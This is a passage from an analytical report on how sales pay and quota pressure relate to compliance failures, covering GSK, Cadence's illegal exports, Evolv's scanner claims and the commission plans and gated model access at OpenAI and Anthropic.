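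GSK kept the split between fixed and variable pay at 75% to 25% and capped bonuses, though it raised the maximum for specialty representatives. It planned to watch sales data for signs of abuse, carry out spot checks and require ethics training with certification twice a year. Anyone who broke the rules would lose at least their variable pay. These precautions are sensible, but the conduct test that Lloyds tied to its bonuses shows that making pay depend on good conduct can achieve little.

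GSK said it made the change to recruit experienced representatives who could discuss complicated specialty medicines. Rivals competed hard for these people. GSK had recently bought a cancer-drug company, Tesaro, and had 17 cancer treatments in clinical trials. Bloomberg's *Glaxo Changes How It Pays Sales Reps as Drugmaker Bets on Cancer* (2019) described the change as an attempt to spur growth under a new chief executive, Emma Walmsley. GSK had also decided the previous October to resume paying doctors to promote its medicines.

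The recruitment argument is plausible. With the pay figures above, a representative who expects to sell 40% above target would earn an extra $12,000 at a rival that paid for individual sales, but almost nothing extra from a large shared target. However, GSK gave no figures for resignations or failed recruitment, and it did not explain why higher salaries would not have solved the problem. It may also have wanted individual incentives to make its representatives work harder.

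GSK also restored individual targets in cancer treatment, where they could be particularly risky. Legitimate off-label prescribing is so common there that a representative who pushed an unapproved use might be hard to spot. The same conflict could arise in AI if the most capable systems need the most expert salespeople and are also the most dangerous to sell to the wrong customer.

Legal obligations may have kept the reform in place for longer than GSK wanted. In June 2014, GSK settled with 45 state attorneys general for $105 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The Idaho Attorney General's *Consent Judgment* required the company to keep Patient First or something equivalent until 1 March 2019. Individual targets returned four months after that date. Even basing primary care pay on the sales of smaller groups would probably have broken the settlement's terms, which barred pay based on sales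 in a manager's district.

It is just as hard to tell how far GSK began the reform voluntarily. GSK announced the programme two years before the 2012 settlement, but Pharmaceutical Executive's *Compliance Kulture* says the company created it partly in response to the Justice Department and the inspector general. However, GSK changed pay in 150 countries, which neither American agreement required. British and Canadian representatives got individual targets back at the same time as the Americans, although no American court order had applied to them. Commercial pressure therefore probably explains the reversal better than the expiry of the settlement, which mainly determined when GSK could bring individual targets back in the United States.

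### The cost of changing alone

When GSK first announced the plan, Pink Sheet's *Pharma Industry Likely To Take Wait-And-See Approach* predicted that rivals would probably watch and wait. Carmen Ortiz, the US Attorney in Massachusetts, hoped when GSK was sentenced that the rest of the industry would follow it. Bloomberg wrote in 2019 that few drug makers had. GSK said that it was still the only company to have made a broad change, and that its peers still used individual targets across countries and products.

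GSK had an interest in saying so, because it was using its isolation to justify the retreat. But no source names a large rival that did the same, and being alone would have made it harder for GSK to keep its best sellers, who could go to a competitor that paid them for their own results. Weaker sellers had more reason to stay. A company in this position can raise everyone's salary, accept losing some good people, or go back to individual targets.

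Dropping commission would put a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to drop it at the same time. Britain's ban on commission for investment advice applied to every advice firm, so an adviser could not escape it by moving to a competitor. AI companies would find it hard to arrange this privately, because agreements between competing employers about pay can break competition law. A regulator could impose a common rule, or a large government customer could require one from all its suppliers. Without a common rule, a company that sells without commission, as OpenAI did for a time, has to compete for salespeople with rivals that pay it.

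## Cadence and Evolv: technology sales hidden from company controls

Prosecutors blamed sales targets for much of what GSK did. The connection with pay is harder to establish in two more recent technology cases. Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company, sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university without the licence it legally needed. Evolv Technologies sold AI weapons scanners to schools using claims that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called false. Evolv also found that its staff had hidden the terms of some sales from the company's accountants.

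Cadence admitted the facts set out in the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), so they are better established than the whistleblowers' allegations against drug companies. But the company and the prosecutors negotiated the wording, and the export regulator's account is less favorable to Cadence's managers.

### How export screening works

The law effectively forces companies selling American technology abroad to screen exports before a sale goes through. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires a licence for some exports, depending on the product, country, user and intended use. It also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations it has reason to think are acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy. A company needs a licence to send these organisations anything the rules cover, even if other customers in the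 same country can buy it without one.

Companies therefore compare each customer's name and address with the list, ask what the product is for and pass doubtful cases to compliance staff. A company can't protect itself by not asking, because under the rules it "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and the authorities can infer that awareness from a deliberate failure to look.

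In February 2015 BIS added the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission, to its Entity List. The university had used American components in its TianHe supercomputers, which BIS believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's tools, which engineers use to design chips and test the designs, fell into lightly controlled categories, so whether a sale was legal depended almost entirely on the buyer.

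A simple name check could not settle that, because Cadence had known this customer since 2002 as the Central South CAD Center, a name BIS did not add to the list until June 2022. The street address in Cadence's database did not exist, but it closely resembled one on the university's campus.

### What the sales staff knew and whom they told

The local sales staff knew who the customer was. On the day BIS listed the university, Cadence's export control officer sent an email telling staff, including some in China, that any sales to the university would need licences. Three months later the head of sales in China warned colleagues to be careful how they referred to the customer, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 the account executive told a professor at the university that future projects could continue under the CAD Center's name or another one. That March a regional sales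 director explained the embargo at a quarterly sales review, which the vice president of sales for Asia-Pacific attended.

Until 2019 Cadence had only one export control officer, who ran its whole compliance programme. The officer trained the account executive and two of the managers above them, and at least one course told staff to report warning signs such as a customer's direct involvement with the Chinese military. The sales staff did not report what they knew. In October 2019 a senior sales manager had a colleague withdraw a weekly report on Chinese customers and reissue it without its reference to the Chinese army.

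In January 2019 Cadence asked the CAD Center for a letter confirming that the center's purchases involved no prohibited user or use, and sales continued, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*. As with the forms for Insys's opioid, the party giving the assurance wanted the sale to go through.

### The evidence in Cadence's own files

In mid-2020 BIS tightened its rules on military customers, and Cadence's compliance staff reviewed the company's Chinese accounts. They found no public record that the CAD Center existed. But Cadence's own records connected it to the university, and the company ended the relationship in September 2020, more than five and a half years after BIS listed the university.

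Signs of the customer's identity had been accumulating in ordinary business records for years, so the reviewers did not need a confession from the sales team.

| Record | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Customer database | Contacts with university email addresses |
| Training invitations from 2014 onwards | The university would pay the trainees' expenses |
| Contract documents from 2017 and 2018 | The university named as a party |
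| A sales representative's 2017 expense report | The same customer under both names |
| Service records | Equipment installed on the university's campus |
| Credit reviews since 2011 | No financial information about the customer at all |

Cadence should have asked the question as soon as BIS listed the university, based on the 2014 invitations alone. It presumably missed them because it mainly screened the names in its customer list and relied on sales staff to report anything odd. AI developers, some of which also refuse customers by country, could avoid this mistake by rechecking existing customers whenever the rules change. Reviewers would need access to support requests, billing and login records, as well as the seller's notes.

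Staff outside sales had also seen some of the evidence. One technician described the site as a "military based campus", and another explained that it had no email or internet access because of strict military rules. In April 2020 a credit manager looking into the customer wrote that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A finance vice president suggested relying on the customer's payment history, and Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of products to it. The credit check was meant to protect Cadence from unpaid bills, so a customer nobody could identify could still pass it by paying.

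These exchanges make it less likely that a few local sellers deceived head office. In June 2017 the vice president for Asia-Pacific told a senior vice president that the customer was the design arm of the company behind TianHe, the world's second-fastest supercomputer. The senior vice president replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs. Let's sign them up." BIS had listed the university because of TianHe. The senior vice president may not have known that, but could probably have found out with one question to the export control officer.

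### A transfer that the compliance staff knew about

After cutting off the CAD Center, Cadence agreed to transfer the centre's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer not yet on the Entity List. Nobody had to deceive head office for this to happen. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal company, and Phytium promised not to let anyone from a listed organisation use the products. But the head of the CAD Center had already told Cadence that the centre was "effectively" Phytium, and the two shared staff.

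Checking whether Phytium was separate also missed the main legal problem. The rules forbid a company from transferring a product when it knows that someone has already exported it illegally. By then Cadence knew that the university had received the software, so transferring it to Phytium would have been a violation even if Phytium had been independent.

Emails from November 2020 suggest that the people who were supposed to control the sale shared the sales team's commercial worries. In a discussion of what to do about equipment on loan to the CAD Center, one vice president wrote that the first priority was to keep the customer happy. A deputy general counsel asked whether failing to resolve the loan problem could affect revenue from a new hardware deal. Company lawyers normally ask about revenue, and one email can't show what decided the matter. Still, moving a decision from sales to the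 legal department does little good if the lawyers also worry about losing the customer.

Cadence transferred software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021, around the time BIS subpoenaed it. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March, eight days before BIS added Phytium to the list too.

Cadence's licence keys were a more effective control than its employees. Gaps in the company's systems allowed three other customers, including Huawei, to keep downloading its software after BIS had listed them, but most of the downloads were useless because the customers never received the keys needed to run them. An AI developer that runs its models on its own servers has a stronger control, since it can shut off an account at any time. It would lose that advantage if it gave a customer a copy of the model.

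### What Cadence paid

Cadence admitted to at least 56 illegal exports worth about $45.3 million. Twenty-two were hardware loans, so an approval step that covered only paid contracts would have missed about 40% of them.

In July 2025 the company agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, pay a $72.5 million fine and forfeit $45.3 million. BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million, but the two agencies credited part of each other's penalties. Cadence's *Commitments and Contingencies* reports that it paid $140.6 million in total, about three times the value of the exports. Even if the exports had been pure profit, the sales would have lost money on average unless the chance of detection was below about a third. The total doesn't include whatever the tools contributed to Chinese weapons research, which nobody has put a dollar value on.

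The agreement also put Cadence on probation for three years and required it to strengthen its compliance programme. BIS ordered two internal audits. Prosecutors decided an independent monitor was unnecessary because Cadence had already hired more compliance staff and improved its screening. They gave the company only partial credit for cooperation because it had not done enough to obtain some employees' messages or arrange interviews with staff in China.

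Cadence dismissed the account executive in September 2024, four years after it cut off the customer. The compliance terms require the company to reward good conduct and discipline violations, but they don't restrict sales commissions as GSK's agreement did.

### How much commission explains

The plea agreement gives figures for how much the sellers' pay depended on the illegal customer, which is rare in cases of this kind. In 2020, commission that may have come from the CAD Center made up almost 50% of the account executive's total pay. For the three managers above the account executive, the share was between 0.47% and 1.44%.

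Suppose the account executive earned $200,000 that year and each manager earned $400,000. An honest report would have lost the company a customer that accounted for nearly $100,000 of the account executive's pay and between about $1,900 and $5,800 of each manager's.

The account executive therefore had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Direct commission is a poor explanation for the managers' conduct, including that of the one who had the reference to the army removed. They may have needed the account to meet their teams' quotas, or may just have valued an important customer. The Asia-Pacific vice president described himself as a good friend of the CAD Center's chief executive. He had also complained in 2016 that Cadence was losing business to competitors because it would not ship hardware until the customer paid an overdue bill, and putting everyone on salary would not have removed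 that worry.

The pay figures cover only one year, in which the customer ordered almost $20 million of products, but the concealment began in 2015. According to the Department of Justice, commissions "incentivized achieving certain sales quotas", but the agreement contains no statement that they caused anyone to hide the customer's identity. The record proves that salespeople hid facts from company controls and that one of them stood to lose a great deal by speaking up, but not that commission or quota pressure was the cause.

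### AI servers diverted to China

In a much larger case involving the hardware that runs AI, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). According to the indictment, he helped mislead a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were already in China. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty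 to sending AI servers to China* (2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). The reported allegations concern the deception of export authorities and don't mention commission or quotas, although one defendant managed sales.

### Evolv's claims to schools

Evolv makes walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to look for weapons, so that people can enter a school or stadium without emptying their bags. Cadence's customer knew exactly what it was buying, but in November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of misleading its customers about how well the scanners found weapons and ignored harmless belongings. The FTC also challenged claims that the scanners were more accurate, faster and cheaper to run than ordinary metal detectors.

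According to the complaint, the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a knife that someone then used to stab a student, while setting off alarms for items such as laptops and water bottles. A school can make such a scanner more sensitive, but then staff have to search more bags. Customers are likely to notice false alarms much sooner than missed weapons, because false alarms hold up the queue every morning, while a missed knife goes unnoticed unless someone finds or uses it. A seller who exaggerates how many weapons the scanner catches may therefore go unchallenged for years, endangering pupils who had no part in the purchase.

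Evolv settled, so no court tested the allegations. The company stressed that the FTC had not challenged the scanners' fundamental effectiveness. The settlement banned Evolv from making misleading claims about its products and required it to let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. These contracts generally committed schools for several years. Evolv did not have to pay a fine.

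A right to cancel also affects how a company should pay commission. Suppose a seller earns 10% at signing on a four-year, $400,000 contract with a school. If the school cancels after two years and pays only half, she has received $40,000, when 10% of what the school paid is $20,000. Paying her commission as the school pays would prevent the excess without a clawback. It would also give her a small reason to describe the product accurately, since a disappointed customer is more likely to cancel.

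The FTC's case concerned what Evolv told its customers and did not establish why Evolv made those claims. Salespeople on commission may have repeated them more eagerly, but the claims were in the company's own marketing, and a salaried seller using the same brochure could have misled a school just as badly. The case is therefore evidence about misleading claims for AI products, but it provides no reliable evidence about the effect of commission. It also doesn't show salespeople hiding facts from company controls, as they did at Cadence, because Evolv itself had approved the message.

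### Side terms kept from the accountants

Evolv's other problem did involve bypassing an internal control. In October 2024, a month before the FTC acted, the company announced that an internal investigation had found sales terms that were not in the written contracts. The affected deals included sales to one of its largest resellers, and staff had not shared some of the terms with the accountants.

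Accountants need to know every term because a promise outside the contract can change whether a sale has happened. If a reseller signs for $1 million of scanners with a private assurance that it can return them, an accountant who sees only the contract would count the revenue at once, even though the company may have to wait.

Evolv told investors not to rely on its accounts from the second quarter of 2022 to the middle of 2024. It said some employees had engaged in misconduct, and it replaced its chief executive within days. The announcement did not attribute the side terms to commission or quotas. Pressure to report sales by the end of a quarter would be an obvious motive, but executives who want to show investors rapid growth feel it too, however they pay their sellers. The company's disclosures establish only that people involved in sales withheld facts from the staff who checked those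 sales.

The same method could defeat a safety review at an AI company. A seller could submit a contract with full monitoring and privately assure the customer that nobody would act on what the monitoring found. The reviewer would then approve terms that differed from the real deal. Auditors address this risk by writing to customers to ask whether they have any other agreement with the company, and an AI company could do the same before it switches on access. An honest customer would probably mention the promise, but one who wanted to misuse the system would have reason to deny it, so the company would also have to make sure that sellers had no power to keep such a promise.

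## How OpenAI and Anthropic pay their salespeople

At Cadence, almost half of one seller's pay in 2020 may have come from a customer the law barred from buying. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish figures like that, but their job advertisements give a fair idea of how they pay their salespeople. Anthropic was already calculating commissions in 2025. OpenAI was still saying at the end of that year that it paid none, but about six months later it was advertising sales jobs with commission.

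### Selling without commission

Maggie Hott, who built the sales team for the business version of ChatGPT, discussed OpenAI's policy of not paying sales commission in an interview with Harry Stebbings, the founder of the investment firm 20VC. The interview appeared on 24 December 2025 as the SaaStr podcast *Why OpenAI Doesn't Pay Sales Commission (And Why It Works)*.

The reasons SaaStr's written summary gives for not paying commission are mostly about teamwork. Sellers on commission hoard deals, fight over territories and are slow to help colleagues, while a salaried seller can pass a customer to whoever would serve it best. Slack and Stripe also paid no commission in their early years. According to the summary, going without commission is easier for a company with enough money to offer competitive salaries and valuable shares.

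None of these reasons concerns dangerous customers, but the policy may have helped with them. A seller who loses nothing by passing a deal to a colleague also loses little by passing it to a safety reviewer. Shares are also a safer reward than commission, because one contract barely changes the value of a large company, while a disaster could greatly reduce it.

Some of the pay may have varied even then. *OpenAI Pays Zero Commission* (Sylvester, 2026) put the variable part at 18% of a seller's pay and tied it to team and company results. That would be about $54,000 a year on the article's average earnings of about $300,000. But the same article says that every OpenAI seller earned a fixed salary, and Sylvester runs a company that sells software to sales teams. OpenAI's own job ads mention "performance-related bonus(es) for eligible employees", but the same wording appears in ads that offer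 commission, so it is probably standard text and doesn't settle whether pay varied.

OpenAI's salespeople had sales targets before they had commission. In January 2026 the company advertised for an account director, a senior salesperson who looks after a few large customers, who would "own a consumption revenue target". OpenAI hasn't said what happened to people who missed their targets. At Wells Fargo, fear of dismissal drove misconduct more than bonuses did, so OpenAI's salespeople may have felt pressure to close doubtful deals even without commission.

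### When commission appeared

The January ad, OpenAI's *Account Director, Large Enterprise* (2026), offered a salary and shares, as did a copy of OpenAI's *Account Director, Digital Natives Growth* from the start of June. *Sales Manager, Large Enterprise*, from the same week, listed only a salary. The earliest known offer of commission is in an OpenAI ad, archived on 21 June, for a job selling to startups. OpenAI then offered commission in *Sales Manager, Enterprise Digital Natives* and *Sales Manager, Digital Natives*, and by late September in a new version of *Account Director, Large Enterprise*. OpenAI's *Account Director, Tech* is an exception.

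| Date in 2026 | Job | Salary | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Account director, large companies | $350,000 | Not mentioned |
| 3 June | Sales manager, large companies | $302,000–$350,000 | Not mentioned |
| 4 June | Account director, growing internet companies | $290,000 | Not mentioned |
| 21 June | Account director, startups | $324,000–$360,000 | Offered |
| 2 July | Sales manager, large internet companies | $240,000–$252,000 | Offered |
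| 7 August | Sales manager, internet companies | $216,000–$252,000 | $216,000–$252,000 |
| 3 September | Account director, technology companies | $430,000–$480,000 | Not mentioned |
| 27 September | Account director, large companies | $189,000–$240,000 | Offered |

Only the January date is a posting date. The others are the dates someone saved a copy, so OpenAI may have written those ads earlier.

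The best comparison is the job of selling to large companies, which OpenAI advertised under both systems. In January an account director in San Francisco would have earned a salary of $350,000. By September she would have earned a salary of at most $240,000, at least $110,000 less, plus commission. The ad doesn't give the amount of commission. If it matched the salary, as it did for the sales manager job advertised in August, she would earn between $378,000 and $480,000 for meeting her target. She could earn more than before, but she would lose far more pay in a bad year.

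This may also explain the exception. The top of the technology range, $480,000, is exactly twice the top salary for selling to large companies in September, so that ad may have combined salary and commission. Or OpenAI may have kept some senior sellers on fixed pay.

The August ad matters most for safety, because a sales manager whose pay is half commission is a poor choice to approve exceptions for her own team. The ad doesn't specify what her commission depends on, but it is presumably her team's sales, as it was for the managers at Lloyds. The job also includes setting standards for "deal quality" and working closely with the legal and compliance teams, so she would be responsible for both caution and revenue but directly rewarded only for revenue.

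OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced or explained the change. Competition for customers is one possible reason. Sylvester had asked in February whether the policy would survive once Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were competing for the same customers. The timing fits, since Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026 and commission appeared in OpenAI's job ads before the end of that quarter. Recruitment is another possible reason. GSK brought back individual targets partly because its rivals offered them, and Anthropic was offering commission to people OpenAI might want to hire.

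The work also seems to have changed. The January ad was for someone to manage "a small number of key accounts". The September ad was for someone with a "hunter mentality" who could create demand, even at companies that had not yet planned or budgeted for an AI project. That would fit Inderst and Ottaviani's prediction that firms pay more commission when customers are harder to find. Job ads can't show whether OpenAI has also become less careful about whom it sells to.

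### Anthropic's plan and the rules behind both

Anthropic lists sales pay as on-target earnings. Its job ad for a *Strategic Account Executive, Tech*, archived in April 2026, gives a range of $290,000 to $435,000, including commission or bonus. The seller has to "meet and exceed revenue quotas". The ad doesn't give commission's share of the total, but if it were half, the variable part would be $145,000 to $217,500. The hypothetical seller with the doubtful $400,000 contract, whose on-target earnings are $300,000, would be near the bottom of Anthropic's range.

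Anthropic also asks that applicants "feel strongly" about developing AI safely. This could help, but applicants can easily claim to feel that way in an interview, and Hott herself warned that salespeople interview well because selling is their job.

Both companies employ people to run these plans, and their job ads describe the work. Anthropic's *Incentive Compensation Partner*, in an ad archived in November 2025, would track sellers against quota and calculate commissions. Anthropic's *Incentive Compensation System Engineer* would turn the plan into software, including the rules for which sales count and how exceptions are handled. OpenAI's *Compensation Operations Manager* would administer quotas, credits and regular payouts under "scalable commission policies", and work with the legal department on approvals and audits. OpenAI's *GTM Incentive Design* ad also covers rules for changing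 quotas during the year and measuring how well the incentives work.

Besides salespeople, the OpenAI plans cover the Technical Success team, which helps customers put the models to use, and the staff who work with partner companies. Technical staff are the people most likely to notice that a customer is using a model for something it didn't mention in the sales meetings. OpenAI doesn't say in its ad what their variable pay depends on, and it would matter a lot whether that is the customer's spending or something like how well the system works.

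These ads include no terms that reduce commission when a sale turns out to be unsafe or protect a seller who turns a customer away. That doesn't show that the pay plans lack such terms, since a job ad is only a page or two long. A company could easily keep its safety conditions in the pay plan, a separate conduct policy or the process for approving deals. Developers also restrict who can buy some of their most capable models, and those limits may apply whatever the seller earns.

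The ads do show that both companies want systems that could carry out such terms. Software that can exclude a sale from a seller's total because of a billing dispute could also exclude one that a safety reviewer has rejected. American drug companies did something similar when they removed risky prescribers from a representative's call list. But it is hard to tell from the ads who would have the authority to write such a rule. Anthropic's *Finance Variable Compensation Lead* is to design pay that fits the company's "business objectives, values, and growth trajectory". Those values could include safety, but the job is in the finance department and involves working mainly with finance and sales.

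### Pay that depends on use

Business customers of an AI company often pay by usage, normally measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A signed contract is then only an estimate of what the customer will spend, so the company could base commission on the amount the customer commits to spend, the customer's total usage, or the growth in that usage from the year before.

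Suppose a customer used $1 million worth of an AI model last year and now commits to spending at least $1.2 million this year. One seller would earn 5% of the commitment, another would earn 5% of everything the customer uses this year, and a third would earn 30% of any increase in usage over last year. If the customer used exactly what it had committed to, each seller would earn $60,000.

| What the customer uses this year | Paid on committed spend | Paid on total usage | Paid on added usage |
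|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| $1.2 million | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| $1.8 million | $60,000 | $90,000 | $240,000 |

A seller paid on committed spend earns nothing from what happens after the customer signs. She has a strong reason to get a large commitment, and might exaggerate what the model can do to get it. A customer that has bought more than it needs may then look for ways to use up the rest, including some it would not otherwise have considered. But the seller has no financial reason to defend the customer if someone later asks what it is doing with the model.

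A seller who is paid based on total usage wants the customer to keep using the model. She will probably visit more often and learn more about how the customer uses it, which makes her a better source of information. But she loses money if she reports something that leads to a restriction on that use.

Paying commission on added usage gives sellers the strongest incentive to keep usage high. Suppose a customer is on course to use $1.8 million, and a reviewer wants to stop one application that accounts for $300,000 of that. Stopping it would cost the first seller nothing, the second $15,000 and the third $90,000 in commission. The third seller also does best with new customers, because all their usage counts as growth. A new customer that used $600,000 in its first year would earn her $180,000. New customers whose usage rises very quickly are often successful startups, but a criminal operation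 or an unauthorised reseller would show the same pattern.

Usage-based pay works as a mild form of deferral. The commission arrives gradually and stops when the company closes the account, so the company doesn't have to recover money it has already paid, as it might with pay at signing. The date of signing also matters less, so a seller has less reason to offer to switch off monitoring in the last week of a quarter. But the seller has more reason to influence later decisions, such as whether to raise a customer's usage limit or relax a filter that blocks many of its requests.

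A seller's incentives also depend on how the customer pays. When a company charges by the token, the customer pays even for failed attempts, and a seller on usage-based pay earns commission on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* describes an alternative in which OpenAI bears the cost of failures. If commission were based on those payments, a seller would have more reason to care whether the system worked as she had promised. But she would still earn commission when a customer succeeded in using it for harm.

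Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its commission formula. OpenAI's September job ad makes the account director responsible for turning "signed agreements into production usage and sustained growth", and its July ad for a sales manager mentions "consumption growth", so usage after signing clearly counts towards their targets and probably affects their commission. Anthropic's ads for jobs running its sales pay plan list experience with consumption-based pay as an advantage, which suggests that it uses this kind of commission or is considering it.

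### Pressure for revenue before the listings

OpenAI had a couple of sales representatives when Aliisa Rosenthal became its head of sales in June 2022. According to Fortune (2026), she eventually oversaw more than 300 people in sales and related work. SaaStr says the team Hott helped build grew from 10 people to 500. Training rarely keeps up with such fast growth. Sylvester writes that when Hott was building the team, everyone had been at the company for less than six months.

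OpenAI's sales leadership has also changed quickly. Fortune's *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI’s first revenue chief* (2025) reports that OpenAI named Denise Dresser, then chief executive of Slack, to the role in December 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Dali Rajic would replace her, and praised his experience of running "disciplined, metrics-led revenue organizations". It also hired a recruiting firm to help build the sales team. The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* notes that neither OpenAI nor Dresser had said why she was leaving. The head of sales for the Americas, who had been in the job for five months, left soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI loses a second sales leader in a week to Salesforce*.

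OpenAI's job ads mentioned commission by June, so Rajic can't have introduced it, though he may have extended it. The turnover matters more for accountability, because an executive who sets a quota and leaves within the year will be working elsewhere by the time anyone discovers what staff did to meet it. To address this problem, GSK held back part of executives' bonuses for three years under its agreement with the American government.

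In September, Rajic hired Brian McCarthy from SpaceX to run worldwide sales. McCarthy said OpenAI has a responsibility to get such powerful technology right, which he said includes helping customers use it safely (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*). OpenAI hasn't said whether its salespeople's pay will reflect that responsibility.

These salespeople are under heavy commercial pressure. Businesses now bring OpenAI more revenue than consumers do, according to Fortune (2026), and the company plans to list its shares in 2027. *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also preparing for a listing and appears to be ahead.

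On 3 December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's most important measure would now be "time-discounted revenue", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Under this measure, expected revenue counts for less the later it arrives. At a discount of 20% a year, for example, $100 expected in two years would count as about $69 today. Brockman asked staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to plan over six months rather than two years. The same day, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its target.

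A revenue measure leaves out the harm a sale might do. The doubtful $400,000 contract would add its full value to the total, but the $500,000 of expected harm in the earlier example would not be counted. Discounting makes little difference, because the measure would leave out the harm even if it were going to happen tomorrow. A six-month horizon could make the problem worse if it spread to sales, since misuse may take much longer than that to be discovered.

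One memo is limited evidence. Brockman was writing to all staff about which projects to choose, and the reports don't describe any instruction to accept riskier customers. He also told staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). OpenAI said that its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, so the sales team may not be the main cause of the shortfall. But salespeople will have read the memo too, and it may make them less willing to question a contract in December.

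Competition between the two developers also affects what sellers can offer. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts for customers that use up the tokens they have bought, while OpenAI has been more flexible. Being strict about discounts protects the company from the kind of discounting that Larkin measured, but it could lead customers to ask for other concessions, such as looser monitoring.

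### Cloud companies and other resellers

Businesses can also buy access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, and to Anthropic's through Amazon's and Google's. The developer's pay plan doesn't cover the cloud company's salespeople, just as GSK's didn't cover those at its partner companies. OpenAI's partnership staff also have variable pay, so people at both OpenAI and the cloud company could gain from the same questionable deal.

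In December 2025 *The Information* reported that some Microsoft sales units had lowered their growth targets for certain AI products after many salespeople missed them. Microsoft replied that the publication had confused growth targets with quotas, and that the company had not lowered its overall sales quotas for AI products. Either way, Microsoft has quotas specifically for AI, and British regulators count minimum sales requirements for particular products among the riskier features of sales pay. If Microsoft did lower some targets, that probably made careless selling a little less likely.

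Microsoft's salespeople may also be close to decisions about safeguards, since customers with a Microsoft account team can apply for modified monitoring or filters. The risk depends on whether the people who decide on these applications have the same sales targets as the account team.

Smaller resellers could be a greater worry. A consultancy that keeps 15% of what its customer pays would make $60,000 from a $400,000 contract, and most of that might go to its owner. A small firm also has less to lose than Microsoft, because it can't pay for a disaster and may have little reputation to protect. Changing staff pay would not help much when the owner does the selling.

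### Whether sales pay has led to harm

The job ads and news reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales teams don't link commission to any particular harmful sale, but such a link wouldn't normally come to light there. When someone misuses a model, investigators are likely to look at the user and the model's safeguards long before they ask what the salesperson earned. The figures on Cadence's commissions became public only because prosecutors put them in a plea agreement.

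OpenAI is unusually well placed to test whether commission makes sales riskier, because it moved from fixed pay to commission within about a year, and apparently not in every team at once. The American bank studied by Agarwal and Ben-David similarly moved only half of its loan officers to a bonus. OpenAI could compare teams before and after the change on how often sellers asked for safeguards to be loosened, how many deals reviewers turned down and how many customers later lost access for misuse.

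The comparison would be harder to interpret than the bank's, because OpenAI also changed its revenue chief, released new models and faced stronger competition in the same months. A fall in the number of deals that reviewers turned down could mean either that sellers were finding better customers or that they had stopped mentioning their doubts. OpenAI would need to check a random sample of unflagged deals to tell which.

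## Who may buy the most capable AI models, and who decides

Many salespeople at OpenAI and Anthropic can now earn commission, but they can't sell every model to every customer. In 2026 both companies set up checks on who can buy models that are unusually good at breaking into computer systems. They have published a good deal about what they check, but very little about who makes the decisions and whether those people gain from a sale.

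### An invitation-only model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Criminals could use the same ability to attack systems before anyone repaired them, so Anthropic did not release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

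Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic chose the members, although people who maintain open-source software could apply.

The restriction also covered sales through cloud companies. AWS limited access to organisations on an initial list, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), so an Amazon salesperson couldn't sell the model to anyone else, whatever the commission. But vetting customers doesn't prevent all unauthorised access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of unauthorised people had access from the day of the announcement.

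### Lobbying for access

Companies without access wanted it. *Release tension*, an article from that April, describes an Asian bank whose board called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic.

Anthropic first proposed adding about 70 organisations. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports that the White House objected, citing possible misuse and the computing capacity a wider release would need. In June, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of the new members' software could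 be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

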